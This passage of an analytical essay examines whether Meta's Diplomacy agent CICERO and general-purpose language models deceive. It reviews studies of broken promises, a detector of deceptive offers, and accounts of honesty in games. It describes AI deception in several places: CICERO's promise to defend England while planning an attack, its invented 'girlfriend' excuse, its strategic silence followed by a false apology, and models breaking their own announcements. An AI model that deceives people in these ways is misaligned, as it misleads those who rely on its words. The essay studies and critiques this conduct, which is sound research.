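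Errors could also have made people look worse than they were. If only a third of the flags on people's messages to each other were correct, compared with two-thirds of those on CICERO's messages to people, the two rates would be about equal. The experts checked too few broken commitments to rule out such a difference.

The choice of denominator matters at least as much. CICERO wrote about 205 messages per seat in each game, and people wrote about 107. Counting flagged commitments per seat instead of per message gives 1.3 for CICERO and 1.4 for people, so CICERO's low per-message rate partly reflects how much it wrote. A fairer comparison would divide by the number of promises each side made, which Wongkamjan and colleagues do not report.

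The software also looked only for specific moves, so it could not detect the betrayal of a general agreement to work together against Austria. It had trouble with conditional promises too. For example, it misread Italy's promise to retreat to Budapest if an attack drove its unit out of Serbia.

### How many of the broken commitments were lies

People in these games marked each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, which helps separate lies from changes of mind. In a sample from four games, experts found 16 broken commitments among the marked messages. The senders had marked only three of them as lies. In another case, Germany asked France to keep Burgundy clear. France agreed, marked its message as true, and then broke the agreement. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people sometimes make a commitment honestly and later decide to break it.

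Conversely, of the 75 messages in the sample that senders had marked as lies, the experts counted only three as broken commitments. People often lied about their relationships instead, and no order on the board can disprove that kind of claim.

The two measures can give opposite results. Over all 24 games, people marked 5.3 percent of their messages to CICERO as lies (273 messages), compared with 2.0 percent of their messages to other people (45 messages). But the software flagged a slightly smaller share of their messages to CICERO as broken commitments, 1.22 percent compared with 1.54 percent for messages to other people.

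CICERO did not mark its messages, but its logs similarly record the intent behind each one. If a message conflicted with its intent, the language model had misreported the plan. If the message matched the intent but the final orders did not, CICERO had changed its plan. Wongkamjan and colleagues did not sort the broken commitments this way, and misreported plans could account for many of them. In the developers' test, about 0.9 percent of messages still contradicted the plan after filtering. That is higher than CICERO's corrected rate of broken commitments to people, although the two tests used different games and definitions.

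### Promises by general-purpose language models

Duffy and colleagues reported far higher figures for the language models in their Diplomacy software. Four models each played France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o identified France's promises and sorted them into four types, and another compared them with France's next orders. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2 percent of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2 percent, with the other two models in between.

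| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

The fiftyfold difference between these models' rate and CICERO's is not a direct comparison of treachery, because Duffy and colleagues divided by the number of promises, while Wongkamjan and colleagues divided by the number of messages, most of which contain no promise. A player who sends 1,000 messages, makes 50 promises and breaks 11 of them would have a rate of 22 percent by the first method and 1.1 percent by the second.

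The two studies also counted different things as promises. Under GPT-4o's instructions, phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should..." counted as promises, as did conditional offers. If a player suggested a joint attack and the other player declined, the suggestion could therefore count as a promise and the missing attack as a breach. The second copy of GPT-4o treated a failure to act as a breach too. Its instructions covered whether the player had been under severe pressure, but did not mention offers whose conditions the other side had failed to meet.

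Invalid orders raise the figures further. Between 6 and 14 percent of the models' orders in the benchmark games were invalid, and the software replaced each with an order to hold. A unit that holds cannot give promised support or join a promised attack, but holding is consistent with a promise to leave a neighbour alone. Incompetence alone would therefore produce the pattern in the table, where models break promises of action much more often than promises of restraint. Duffy and colleagues instead interpret the pattern as a sign that models understand which promises would limit their freedom.

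Support for another power was especially easy to get wrong. The software listed the ways a model could support its own units, but models had to work out how to support another power's. They also could not see the full negotiations when writing orders and had to rely on their own summaries, so a model could lose track of a promise that its summary left out. An invalid-order rate of 6 to 14 percent cannot by itself explain why 60 to 78 percent of attack and support promises failed, but that rate covers all orders, and Duffy and colleagues note that support orders were frequently invalid.

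The promises of restraint are better evidence of differences between the models, because a model can usually keep them by doing nothing. Kimi-K2 broke nearly half its defence promises, compared with about a fifth for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the two models' rates for attack and support were much closer. Kimi-K2 also promised more joint attacks, but this explains little of its higher overall rate, since it would still have broken about 48 percent of its promises with Gemini's mix. Eight games per model is a small sample, and the table has no margins of error.

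The judge's reliability is also uncertain. On 50 messages, three runs of GPT-4o with different amounts of randomness agreed 84 percent of the time. Raters who judged at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 68 percent of the time, so the runs achieved half of the possible improvement over chance, a *kappa* of 0.5. This moderate agreement is between runs of the same model, so it doesn't show that a person would have found the same promises or breaches.

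The software could provide further evidence about broken promises, as one of the paper's case studies shows. Kimi-K2, playing France, told Italy to withdraw two armies and offered in return to send an army to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps. Italy complied. A year and a half later in game time, France invaded. Its private diary gave reasons for moving from Tuscany to Rome, so the invasion was deliberate. But a diary entry from the time of the attack cannot show what France had intended when it made the offer, and France had promised only to discuss a demilitarised zone. The summaries that the models wrote after each round of talks would be more useful, because each model had to state which agreed moves it intended to carry out. Duffy and colleagues could have compared these statements with the broken promises, but their judge looked only at messages and orders.

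### Asking for the plan first

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five language-model agents play six simple games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent first wrote down privately what it planned to do and what it planned to announce. The agents then made their announcements in turn, saw everyone's announcements and chose their actions. When an agent's action differed from its announcement, the researchers classed the breach as premeditated if the announcement had already differed from the private plan, and as impulsive if the two had matched.

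How often models broke their announcements varied widely from game to game. In groups made up of a single model, Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in a game that rewards everyone according to the lowest effort in the group, but it broke 61.9 percent of its announcements in the Volunteer's Dilemma, in which one player must bear a cost or everybody loses. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2 to 98.6 percent, and GPT-5.2's from 15.3 to 96.7 percent. In the games with the most breaches, more than 90 percent of the breaches were premeditated.

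GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma was the clear exception, with only 4.5 percent of its breaches premeditated. Changing course makes sense in that game, because an agent that has offered to volunteer no longer needs to if another agent has also offered. Still, GPT-5.2's breach rate rose from 10 percent in the first round to more than 30 percent by the fifth, which Shi and colleagues interpret as learning to rely on others.

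Premeditated breaches did not always do harm. In the Diner's Dilemma, five players split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order an expensive meal at the others' expense. Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, breaking 98.4 percent of their announcements. They still earned more than GPT-5.2 agents, which all ordered the expensive meal.

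Some models became more honest with experience. In the same game, Claude broke all of its announcements in the first round, 6 percent in the second, and between 12 and 28 percent after that. After each round the agents saw the results and rated how much they trusted one another, so the change may be the kind of response to reputation that Kramár and colleagues proposed. GPT-5.2 had the same information but kept breaking 90 to 100 percent of its announcements.

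A private plan is better evidence than an order sheet, but the model still generates it, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it may not reflect the process that produced the action. The format may also encourage lying, because an agent that must state its intended action and announcement separately may infer that they are supposed to differ.

Earlier work by the same group shows how much depends on who makes the promise. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in one-round versions of these games, but the researchers assigned the announcements, so the models had not chosen the promises they broke. They departed from the announced action in 56.6 percent of cases, and most models usually did so without mentioning in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise. This looks more like the Simple Deviator, which ignores its contracts, than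 like a planned lie.

Models that chose their own words broke fewer promises in another game about contributing to a common fund. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports that a Qwen model broke 13.3 percent of its 143 explicit promises, roughly ten times the rate of any other model tested. Grok rarely contributed when playing without communication or a manager, but it deceived others only 0.9 percent of the time, so an uncooperative agent can still be mostly honest.

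Words and actions can also differ when a speaker doesn't carry out a threat. A country that announces a strike and then holds back has broken its word, but to its opponent's benefit. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models declared an intended action each turn before choosing what to do. Claude and GPT-5.2 matched their declarations 72 to 75 percent of the time, and Gemini 50 percent.

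In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues put different models in the same group. Some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as nonbinding, so they could misunderstand each other even when they all understood the announced action. This misunderstanding produced gaps in earnings that appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

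## Whether CICERO was honest

CICERO broke its commitments to people less often per message than people broke theirs to one another. That does not settle whether it was honest, because a player can also mislead others by giving a false excuse or saying nothing.

### What its developers claimed

In their paper, Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled CICERO's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", but acknowledged that it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. Meta (2022) wrote in its announcement that it also aimed to keep CICERO's plans consistent with its dialogue. An agent can describe its current plan accurately in every message and still miss this aim if its earlier promises don't restrict its later plans. CICERO's promises restricted its later plans only weakly.

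Mike Lewis, one of the developers, went further and wrote in 2022 that CICERO would "never intentionally backstab". According to *We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, he explained that its messages matched the actions it planned at the time, but that "sometimes it changes its mind". That explanation makes his claim very hard to disprove, because CICERO replanned whenever it sent or received a message. Any attack on an ally could therefore count as a change of mind, even one it planned seconds after promising peace.

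Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* dropped the word "largely" and described CICERO as totally honest. Andrew Goff, the Diplomacy champion who worked on the project, told Vice that CICERO performed better when it did not lie. He said it did not volunteer information but usually answered specific questions honestly, though he gave no figures for either claim.

### The promise to England

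Park and colleagues searched the transcripts of CICERO's games and concluded that it was "an expert liar". They say that to make an honest commitment, a speaker must mean it when making it and must then keep it. They give examples in which CICERO failed to meet each condition. They do not report how many promises they checked, so the examples show that CICERO misled people but not how often.

They also overstate one of Meta's safeguards when they write that the developers trained CICERO on a "truthful" subset of the data. Meta used that subset only to train the network that labelled messages with intents. The training data for the language model that wrote CICERO's messages also included people's lies.

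In Park and colleagues' main example, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack and that England thought it had French support. CICERO finished the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that a change of mind cannot explain it, because CICERO planned the attack with Germany before it made its promise to England. The LessWrong essay grants that CICERO could technically have changed its plan before each message, but calls this an absurd way to think about deception.

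CICERO's design allows two other explanations. At any one time it had a single set of planned orders for itself, which it used in its messages to all six other players. If that plan did not change, the language model may have failed to follow it. Or the promise may have concerned something outside the plan. An offer to defend England if somebody invades is not an order for the current turn, so the filter that compared drafts with the planned orders could have let it through.

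The language model also had the conversation with Germany in its input when it wrote to England. Players who have just agreed to attack a neighbour presumably often reassure that neighbour, so the model could have copied this double-dealing from human games without the planner choosing it.

Whichever explanation is right, England came to believe something false and CICERO gained from it. That meets Park and colleagues' behavioural definition of deception if such cases form a pattern. Whether the promise was a lie depends on what CICERO planned when it wrote to England, which cannot be determined from the messages and moves. Premeditation would also require a plan to use the promise to help the attack. CICERO's planner chose moves for the current turn and could not plan a series of messages, so it could not have set out to build a fake alliance as a person might.

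### Broken deals and a girlfriend

In the same game, CICERO agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, it played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia's player asked why, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to take guaranteed gains in Turkey and then attack Austria.

If CICERO planned to keep these agreements when it made them, they were broken commitments rather than lies, but it may still have deceived its partners afterwards. The LessWrong essay compares two people who each agree to share a flat and then accept a job in another town. One tells the prospective flatmate at once, while the other says nothing for weeks. CICERO had no procedure for withdrawing a promise it no longer planned to keep, so its partners could go on relying on a plan it had dropped. Under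 the behavioural definition, this is deception by omission if it happened regularly.

CICERO's explanation to Russia may have been true, since the planner could have predicted a Russian attack. But the planner passed only moves to the language model, not the reasons for them. The model therefore wrote the kind of explanation that people give after an attack, whether or not it was the real one, which in a person would be indifference to truth. Brown and colleagues list poor explanations of its own moves among the model's common faults, and they trained a classifier to catch them.

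The last charge concerns a game in which CICERO's servers went down for ten minutes. When CICERO returned, a player asked where it had been, and it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Emily Dinan, another of the developers, had made the exchange public in 2022.

CICERO's plans contained only moves, not facts about its life, so a change of plan cannot explain this message. The developers knew that the language model invented such details and had blocked words that tended to appear in them, including "internet", but this message got through.

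The message was not a lie in the traditional sense, because nothing in CICERO's design kept track of whether it had a girlfriend. It was a lie by Roy Sorensen's broader definition, if a program can assert anything. Park and colleagues suggest that the message may have helped CICERO by making it seem human, but no evidence shows that CICERO chose it for that reason. The model imitated people, who often give a personal excuse after being away from a game.

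### Silence, then an apology

A co-author's account shows that CICERO could mislead people more subtly, by staying silent. In the collection by Dharna and colleagues, published in August 2026, the expert player Markus Zijlstra writes that CICERO generally did not lie about its moves, because each lie would make the other player less willing to trust it later. When CICERO had settled on a move that a player would resent, it stopped writing to that player.

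According to Zijlstra, CICERO fell silent before outright betrayals and before moves that would merely annoy an ally. It sometimes also fell silent after an ally had rejected a plan it strongly favoured and suggested one that was worse for CICERO. On the next turn, it quite often gave the excuse that kept allies cooperating, which was that it would have changed its orders if it had seen their message in time.

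Zijlstra's explanation is that the drafts were honest about the plan and the filter for strategic value rejected all of them. Together with the rest of the design, the process would run as follows:

1. The planner decides to take a province that an ally expects CICERO to leave alone.
2. The language model drafts messages to the ally that fit this plan.
3. If a draft promises peace, it contradicts the plan, and the consistency filter tends to reject it.
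4. If a draft reveals the attack, the ally could defend against it, and the value filter tends to reject it.
5. When no draft is left, CICERO sends nothing, and the ally still believes in the old agreement.
6. On the next turn, the language model has to continue a conversation with a gap in it. People often apologise for a missed message after such a gap, so the model does the same.
7. The apology says nothing about the current orders and keeps the ally friendly, so the filters let it through.

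CICERO's apology added a false statement to the false belief that its silence had left in place. It said it would have changed its orders, but unless the ally's message arrived in the last few seconds, CICERO had already received it, planned again in response, and chosen those orders anyway.

Zijlstra's explanation does not quite match the supplement by Brown and colleagues. The value filter described there removed at most three of eight drafts, so it could not have rejected every draft by itself. Zijlstra may be simplifying, or remembering a different version of CICERO.

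Other parts of the design made silence more likely. The classifiers for nonsense rejected more than half of all drafts. Another rule blocked the first message of a turn if it was shorter than 20 characters, which ruled out a noncommittal "ok". The network that decided when to write had learned from people, and the developers tuned it on 59 situations in which annotators had judged whether to answer or ignore a message. They note that ignoring a player can be an advantage, such as when that player suggests an undesirable plan.

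The developers also added a rule that made CICERO write to any player it planned to cooperate with that turn. After the first two game years, this rule applied to at least one player on 65.5 percent of turns. No such rule covered players CICERO planned to attack, so it was more likely to write to its partners than to its victims, and an attentive player could have taken its silence as a warning.

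The developers designed only part of the pattern of silence and apology. They built the value filter to keep CICERO from giving information to opponents who could use it. The apology came from a language model that had only learned to imitate people. Reinforcement learning trained the part of CICERO that evaluated moves and positions, not the part that wrote messages, although Dharna and colleagues present its behaviour as something a model trained by reinforcement learning discovered. Changing the rewards would therefore have done little to stop the apologies. A rule requiring CICERO to withdraw a promise before breaking it would have dealt with the silence more directly.

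The value filter also comes closer to intentional deception than anything in Facebook's 2017 bots, because it judged each draft message by how a recipient would respond without knowing CICERO's orders. Brown and colleagues write that they built the filter so that "messages affect outcomes only through beliefs".

The filter could remove a draft that revealed an attack on Munich, because Germany would then defend Munich. If Germany were certain to leave Munich empty anyway, the draft would do no harm and the filter would not remove it on those grounds. Keeping Germany ignorant is therefore part of why the filter removes the draft, which is roughly what Ward and colleagues require for an effect to count as intended. But the filter does not measure truth, so it treats an accurate message that wins Germany's help the same as a misleading one that wins the same help.

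Goff told Vice that CICERO did better even when it openly announced its attacks, and that he often does the same when he plays. If he is right, the developers could have made CICERO more open without hurting its results much.

### What players took for lies

In the 24 games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran with people and copies of CICERO, the people marked every message they received as true or as a lie. They marked 14.4 percent of CICERO's messages as lies (1,005 of 6,960) and 7.1 percent of other people's (162 of 2,276). In a survey after the games, they also rated people as more transparent than CICERO.

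These judgments are weak evidence of who was lying. People marked 45 of their own messages to each other as lies. The recipients caught only five of these, and they also marked as lies 157 messages that the senders had not. If they had marked the same number of messages at random, they would have caught about three lies, so their success could easily have been luck.

CICERO did not mark which of its messages were lies, so nobody knows how many of the 1,005 suspicions were right. Checks by software and experts suggest that only about one in 200 of its messages to people broke a commitment. That count leaves out false excuses, false reports about other players and insincere friendship, but these seem unlikely to account for the whole gap between broken commitments and suspicions.

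The players knew that some of their opponents were programs and may have distrusted any message they thought came from one. CICERO also sometimes contradicted itself, which can look like lying. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, told USC Viterbi that CICERO "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous". If a player doesn't believe an honest message, it will count as a perceived lie.

People also lied more often to CICERO than to each other. USC Viterbi reports that they did so once they recognised it as an AI, but the published counts don't separate lies told before a player recognised it from lies told after.

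### Offers that are too good to be true

Because people catch so few lies, some of the same researchers tried to build a warning system. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used CICERO's value network to estimate who would gain if a player accepted a proposed deal and the proposer then broke it.

Suppose Austria asks Italy to move its army from Venice to Apulia, ready for an attack on Turkey, and promises to keep its own army in Trieste. If Austria is lying, it will march into Venice instead. The method compares the players' expected scores in several imagined versions of the turn. The scores in the table are invented.

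| Sign of deception | Comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bait | Italy's score if both follow the proposal, minus its score if it keeps its own plan and Austria stays in Trieste | 0.18 − 0.15 = 0.03 |
| Switch | Italy's score if both follow the proposal, minus its score if it moves and Austria attacks | 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09 |
| Edge | Austria's score if it attacks after Italy has moved, minus its score if it attacks while Italy keeps its own plan | 0.20 − 0.14 = 0.06 |

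Here the offer looks attractive to Italy, but Italy would lose a lot if Austria broke its word, and Austria would gain a lot by doing so. The researchers gave these three numbers and a numerical summary of the message's wording to a small neural network. They trained it on messages from twelve games between people who had marked their own lies, and tested it on 1,000 other messages from those games, 80 of which were lies. For comparison, they asked a small Llama model from 2024 to judge the messages, either directly or by checking them against the moves that CICERO's software predicted.

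| Method | Flagged messages that were lies | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual method | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| The same, with proposals corrected by hand | 96.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama, direct judgment | 9.5% | 55.1% |
| Llama, comparison with predicted moves | 14.7% | 6.5% |

The counterfactual method flagged only 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. When Llama judged the messages directly, it flagged almost half of them, including 412 that were not lies. This was barely better than guessing, since 8 percent of all the messages were lies. A current model would probably do better.

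Wongkamjan and colleagues then applied the method to the large collection of games that Meta had shared with them. It flagged 1.4 percent of the messages, and human reviewers agreed with 72.7 percent of the flags. These players had not marked their lies, so the reviewers compared promises with the orders that followed. A player who had sincerely changed plans could count as deceptive. The researchers report no separate result for messages written by CICERO.

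The method measures whether a speaker has an opportunity to deceive, not whether the speaker intends to. Its only false alarm in the first test was a German proposal to Russia, in which Germany kept a promise it could have gained by breaking. The method also needs a proposal about specific moves, and 41 of the 61 lies it missed contained none that the software could extract. It might have flagged some of CICERO's broken deals, but it could not have caught CICERO's claim to have a girlfriend or its apologies. When CICERO stayed silent, the method would have had no message to examine.

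### Whether the rules excuse it

A Diplomacy player might answer all these charges by pointing out that the rules allow lying and every player knows it. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) offer a way to judge this defence in *Honesty and Its Limits*. They hold that an act is honest toward someone to the extent that it gives that person good reason to trust the agent to cooperate in their shared activity. The same act can therefore be honest in one activity and dishonest in another.

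Their example is a bluff in poker, which is dishonest as a statement about one's cards but not as a move in the game. The other players trust the bluffer only to follow the rules, which allow bluffing but not stacking the deck.

By this account, CICERO's attack on Russia was a legitimate move in Diplomacy and also a broken promise. The defence clears CICERO of cheating, but it does not support Meta's claim about CICERO's honesty. Bakhtin and colleagues presented that honesty as notable because dishonesty is common in Diplomacy, but if the rules made lying honest, there would be no dishonesty to avoid.

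The defence works better for withholding information than for lying. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that a lawyer who withholds facts that would hurt a client is not being dishonest as a lawyer, because the role permits it. Likewise, nobody expects a Diplomacy player to warn an enemy of an attack. An ally with an agreement has more reason to expect an answer, although even allies know that the game has one winner. The apology does more than withhold information, so only the general permission to lie covers it.

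Nejati-Mehr and colleagues also discuss a woman who helps a man to win his trust and later steal his money. Her help is dishonest because it serves the theft. CICERO did not plan beyond the current turn, so it could not have sent friendly messages to prepare a betrayal years later in the game. When it promised support that it planned to give, it was not secretly working toward something else. But for the same reason, the promise was little guide to what it would do a game year later.

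Words like "honest" and "liar" may also not apply to CICERO at all. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues connect honesty with trust, which they distinguish from mere reliance, such as relying on an alarm clock. In their view, only something that it makes sense to treat as a person can be honest or dishonest, and they leave open whether an AI system could qualify. If CICERO does not, then neither Meta's "honest" nor Park and colleagues' "liar" describes it, but we can still ask how far players could rely on its messages. They could usually rely on what it said about its moves that turn, but much less on its explanations and excuses, or on an old agreement after it had stopped sending messages.

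The LessWrong essay similarly argues that lying in a game that rewards it is banal at worst. It objects more to how Meta described CICERO, because developers who call deception a change of mind could hide serious problems in other systems. It speculates that the developers were wilfully naive. But it notes that they released the transcripts in which Park and colleagues found their examples, and says it is very unlikely that the developers had seen all these incidents and chosen to leave them out of the paper.

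### Players who did not know

Diplomacy players accept that their rivals may lie about alliances and moves, but that does not mean they accept a program posing as a human player. CICERO's league opponents did not know during the games that they were playing against a program.

Brown and colleagues give two reasons for not telling the players that an AI was taking part. They wanted to see whether CICERO could pass as a person, and they expected that players who knew about it would try to identify it and then treat it differently. They told the players afterwards and asked for consent to publish the conversations, so the players could refuse publication but had no chance to refuse to take part in the experiment.

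The website's general notice about AI research mentioned that certain game modes let users play against AI agents. This is weak evidence of consent, because a user who read the notice might reasonably have concluded that an ordinary league game did not include AI agents.

The distinction between bluffing and stacking the deck is useful here too. A lie about Munich is part of the game the players agreed to play, while the presence of a program affects what kind of game it is. The comparison to stacking the deck is imperfect because CICERO followed the same rules as everyone else and saw no hidden information. But it could hold six conversations at once without tiring, and it won a tournament that a person would otherwise have won.

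The researchers worried that telling the league players about CICERO would change the results, and it probably would have. In the later games, people knew that programs were playing, and they lied more to CICERO and believed it less. Their behavior also suggests that people care whether they are dealing with a program, which is a reason to tell them.

Meta's researchers could have taken a middle course, as they had in the Diplodocus tournament, by telling players that one of the seven was a program but not which one. CICERO's opponents would then have known what they were agreeing to. It would also have been harder for CICERO to pass as human, and players might have hunted for the program, as some had done in an earlier experiment.

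The secrecy also affects how serious the girlfriend message was. When a player asked where CICERO had been, a truthful answer would have revealed that it was a program. The invented phone call concealed the same fact the researchers were keeping from the player, and players had not clearly agreed to be misled about it. Discussing misuse, Brown and colleagues mention rules requiring bots to identify themselves in commercial and political settings. Park and colleagues want laws requiring AI systems to be clearly distinguishable from human employees.

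## What success in a game says about conduct outside it

Park and colleagues' case for such laws rests partly on how CICERO behaved in a board game. Businesses also reason from games to the world. In Every's *Our New Incubation Raised $3.6 Million to Teach AIs to Play Games*, the media company presents a start-up called Good Start Labs. It argues that because AI Diplomacy asks models to lie, cheat and betray each other, it is an ideal source of training data on alignment and deception. Inferences of this kind need three premises:

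1. The score in the game measures social skill, such as persuading people or keeping allies.
2. The skill carries over to other settings.
3. Conduct in the game reveals a lasting disposition that will also show elsewhere.

Inferences from how an agent plays Diplomacy to its wider abilities and conduct can fail independently of one another. One agent may win through calculation alone. Another may be able to persuade people only about Diplomacy moves, or may lie in Diplomacy and nowhere else.

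### Winning without social skill

Wongkamjan and colleagues doubted that CICERO's messages had much to do with its victories. An experiment by Duffy and colleagues shows more directly how a score can rise for other reasons. The small models in their Diplomacy software often ordered units to hold, or stay in place, so the researchers rewrote the prompts three times to urge the models to attack.

| Prompt | What it told the model | Mistral-Small's orders to hold |
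|---|---|---|
| Original | Little beyond the basics | 58.9% |
| First revision | Support your own attacks first, then those of allies | 45.8% |
| Second revision | Nearly every hold wastes a turn, and even failed attacks tie down enemies | 40.8% |
| Third revision | Holding never wins, and units are "conquistadors, not castle guards" | 24.1% |

With the third revision of the prompts, another small model, Devstral-Small, won nine of ten games as France instead of three. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 2 percent of the time. The new wording concerned orders rather than negotiation, yet an observer who saw only the results might think the model had become a much better diplomat. Some of the improvement may have come from fewer mistakes, since Mistral-Small's support orders succeeded more often with the new prompts.

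General ability also affects the score. Across the models Duffy and colleagues tested, Diplomacy scores correlated at 0.65 with ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. These ratings therefore account for about 42 percent of the variation in Diplomacy scores, although they come from conversations unrelated to alliances.

### A specialist and a general-purpose model

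CICERO can only play Diplomacy, so its success is not evidence of how it would treat a customer. It is evidence about a method of linking language to planning. Developers could build a sales agent on the same design, but they would have to replace the training conversations, the simulator and the estimates of what each outcome is worth.

A general-purpose model, by contrast, uses the same network to play France in Diplomacy, answer customers and write software. If it can work out what a neighbour wants and write a message that exploits this, it has that ability in its other jobs too. It may use the ability less well there, because few workplaces describe a problem as neatly as Duffy and colleagues' software describes the Diplomacy board.

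### What training on games changes

Training on games can improve language models at other tasks, but the games themselves may account for only a little of the improvement. *SPIRAL* (2025) reported that self-play on two-player zero-sum games improved general reasoning. In *GameSmith* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues extended this approach by having a language model write 26 more games. They trained a small Qwen model to imitate a larger model's play and then improve through self-play. The table gives average scores on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning.

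| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None of the training below | 45.5 |
| Imitating the larger model on SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 |
| Imitating the larger model on reasoning problems without games | 60.8 |
| Imitating the larger model on the enlarged set of games | 62.5 |
| The same, followed by self-play | 64.9 |

Imitating the larger model on the enlarged set of games added 17 points, and imitating it on ordinary problems added 15.3. *Stratagem* (2026) suggests one reason games may not add more. Ordinary self-play rewards only the final win or loss, so it strengthens tricks that work in a single game as readily as reasoning that works anywhere. These games are also all zero-sum, so they give a model no practice in cooperating.

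Alex Duffy, who heads Good Start Labs and led the work on the Diplomacy software, claims similar benefits for Diplomacy. *We Trained an AI on a Board Game* (Duffy, 2026) describes a large Qwen model trained on thousands of rounds of the game. The model then did over 10 percent better on other games, such as Hanabi and Wordle. It also improved on Tau2, which tests customer-support conversations, and on IBM's AssetOpsBench, which tests industrial maintenance and monitoring. Duffy's company has a commercial interest in this result. Training a second copy of the model for as long on something else would show how much of the gain came from Diplomacy. A model that does well at customer support may also still break its promises when doing so is to its advantage.

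Other experiments have looked at how training changes conduct. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the 2017 problem with hats, books and balls. Each player demands a quantity of each item. If the demands for an item exceed the supply, the players share it in proportion to their demands.

Suppose there are ten hats and ten books. A hat is worth 10 points to player A and 1 to player B, and a book is worth 1 to A and 10 to B.

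| | B demands only books | B demands everything |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands only hats** | A 100, B 100 | A 50, B 105 |
| **A demands everything** | A 105, B 50 | A 55, B 55 |

Demanding everything earns a player 5 more points whatever the other does, but if both do it, both lose 45. The language models began with cooperative habits, but ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded each agent for its own points, made them greedy in this game and two others. Another training method, Advantage Alignment, also accounts for how an agent's choices affect the other player's rewards, and it produced agents that cooperated but punished greedy opponents. Further training may therefore change how a model behaves in a game. The models were tested on the same games they trained on, so these results don't show whether the greed would spread to other tasks.

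*You Only Align Once* (2026) gives the best evidence that conduct in a game can carry over outside it. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model on examples of cooperative play in a repeated prisoner's dilemma between teams, including the arguments players used to persuade their teammates. They then placed 100 copies in Sugarscape, a simulated world where agents need both sugar and spice and starve if they run out of either. Agents can agree on a trade and then withhold what they promised. A second group of 100 used the untrained model, and both groups received the same prompt telling them to exploit others. The trained agents completed a trade in 91.5 percent of encounters, compared with 21.6 percent for the untrained agents.

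The trained agents met only each other, and their training examples left out retaliation, so an exploitative opponent might have done well against them. The agents also rated their own values on a scale from −1 (pure self-interest) to 1 (pure altruism). The trained agents' ratings rose by only 0.046 from −0.8, which Hsing and colleagues interpret as a change in disposition. The agents traded fairly while still describing themselves as selfish, which is a reason to judge agents by what they do.

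This training imitated cooperation and did not reward winning, so training a model to win at Diplomacy could have the opposite effect. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally (2025)* reports that replacing as little as 1 percent of ordinary training data with bad examples made models dishonest. Those examples did not come from games, but developers who reward a model for winning at Diplomacy still have reason to check its honesty in other tasks afterwards.

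### What the rules contribute to conduct

Diplomacy fixes several conditions that make betrayal more attractive or easier to get away with.

| Condition | In the game | In many other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to lie | The rules allow it and all players know this | Laws, employers and customers punish false statements |
| One winner | Allies must fall out before either can win alone | Both sides of a sale can gain |
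| Known end | CICERO's league games lasted at most eight game years | A business relationship may have no fixed end |
| Anonymity between games | A traitor can start the next game with a clean record | Reviews and repeat customers preserve a record |
| Short turns | CICERO's opponents had five minutes to talk | People can check a claim or ask for advice |

Scoring and instructions can also produce what looks like a character trait, such as a liking for war. In Ricci (2026), *Age of LLM*, 15 language models played 54 matches of a two-player war game in which they could send messages and agree to a ceasefire or peace. They talked a great deal, but only one match ended in peace, while nuclear strikes decided about 85 percent of the matches. A win earned 3 points, peace 1 and defeat nothing, so peace was worth accepting only for a player with less than a one-in-three chance of winning. Unless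 both sides expected mutual destruction, at least one of them should have refused peace. The prompt also began with the two ways to win and mentioned peace only as a way to force a draw, and Ricci acknowledges that this probably affected the outcomes.

An agent's behavior in a game is much more informative about its conduct elsewhere when it goes against the game's incentives than when it follows them. When the rules reward betrayal, even agents that are honest elsewhere may betray their allies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 percent of agents that would cheat a customer also betray an ally in Diplomacy, and that 80 percent of agents that would never cheat a customer do the same. An observer who initially puts the chance that an agent would cheat customers at 10 percent should raise that estimate only to about 12 percent after seeing a betrayal, but lower it to about 3 percent if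 the agent passes up a profitable betrayal.

One reply is that an agent that deceives when a game permits it has still shown that it can deceive. Permission may even make a test better at finding this capacity, because an agent that holds back elsewhere has no reason to hold back in the game. This is a serious point about general-purpose models, since a model that can invent a believable story for Russia in a game of Diplomacy can probably invent one for a customer, and a dishonest user or further training might lead it to do so. That justifies precautions, but it does not show that the model will deceive people when nobody has asked it to. An honest game also does not show that a model is unable to deceive, because it may have had no use for a lie.

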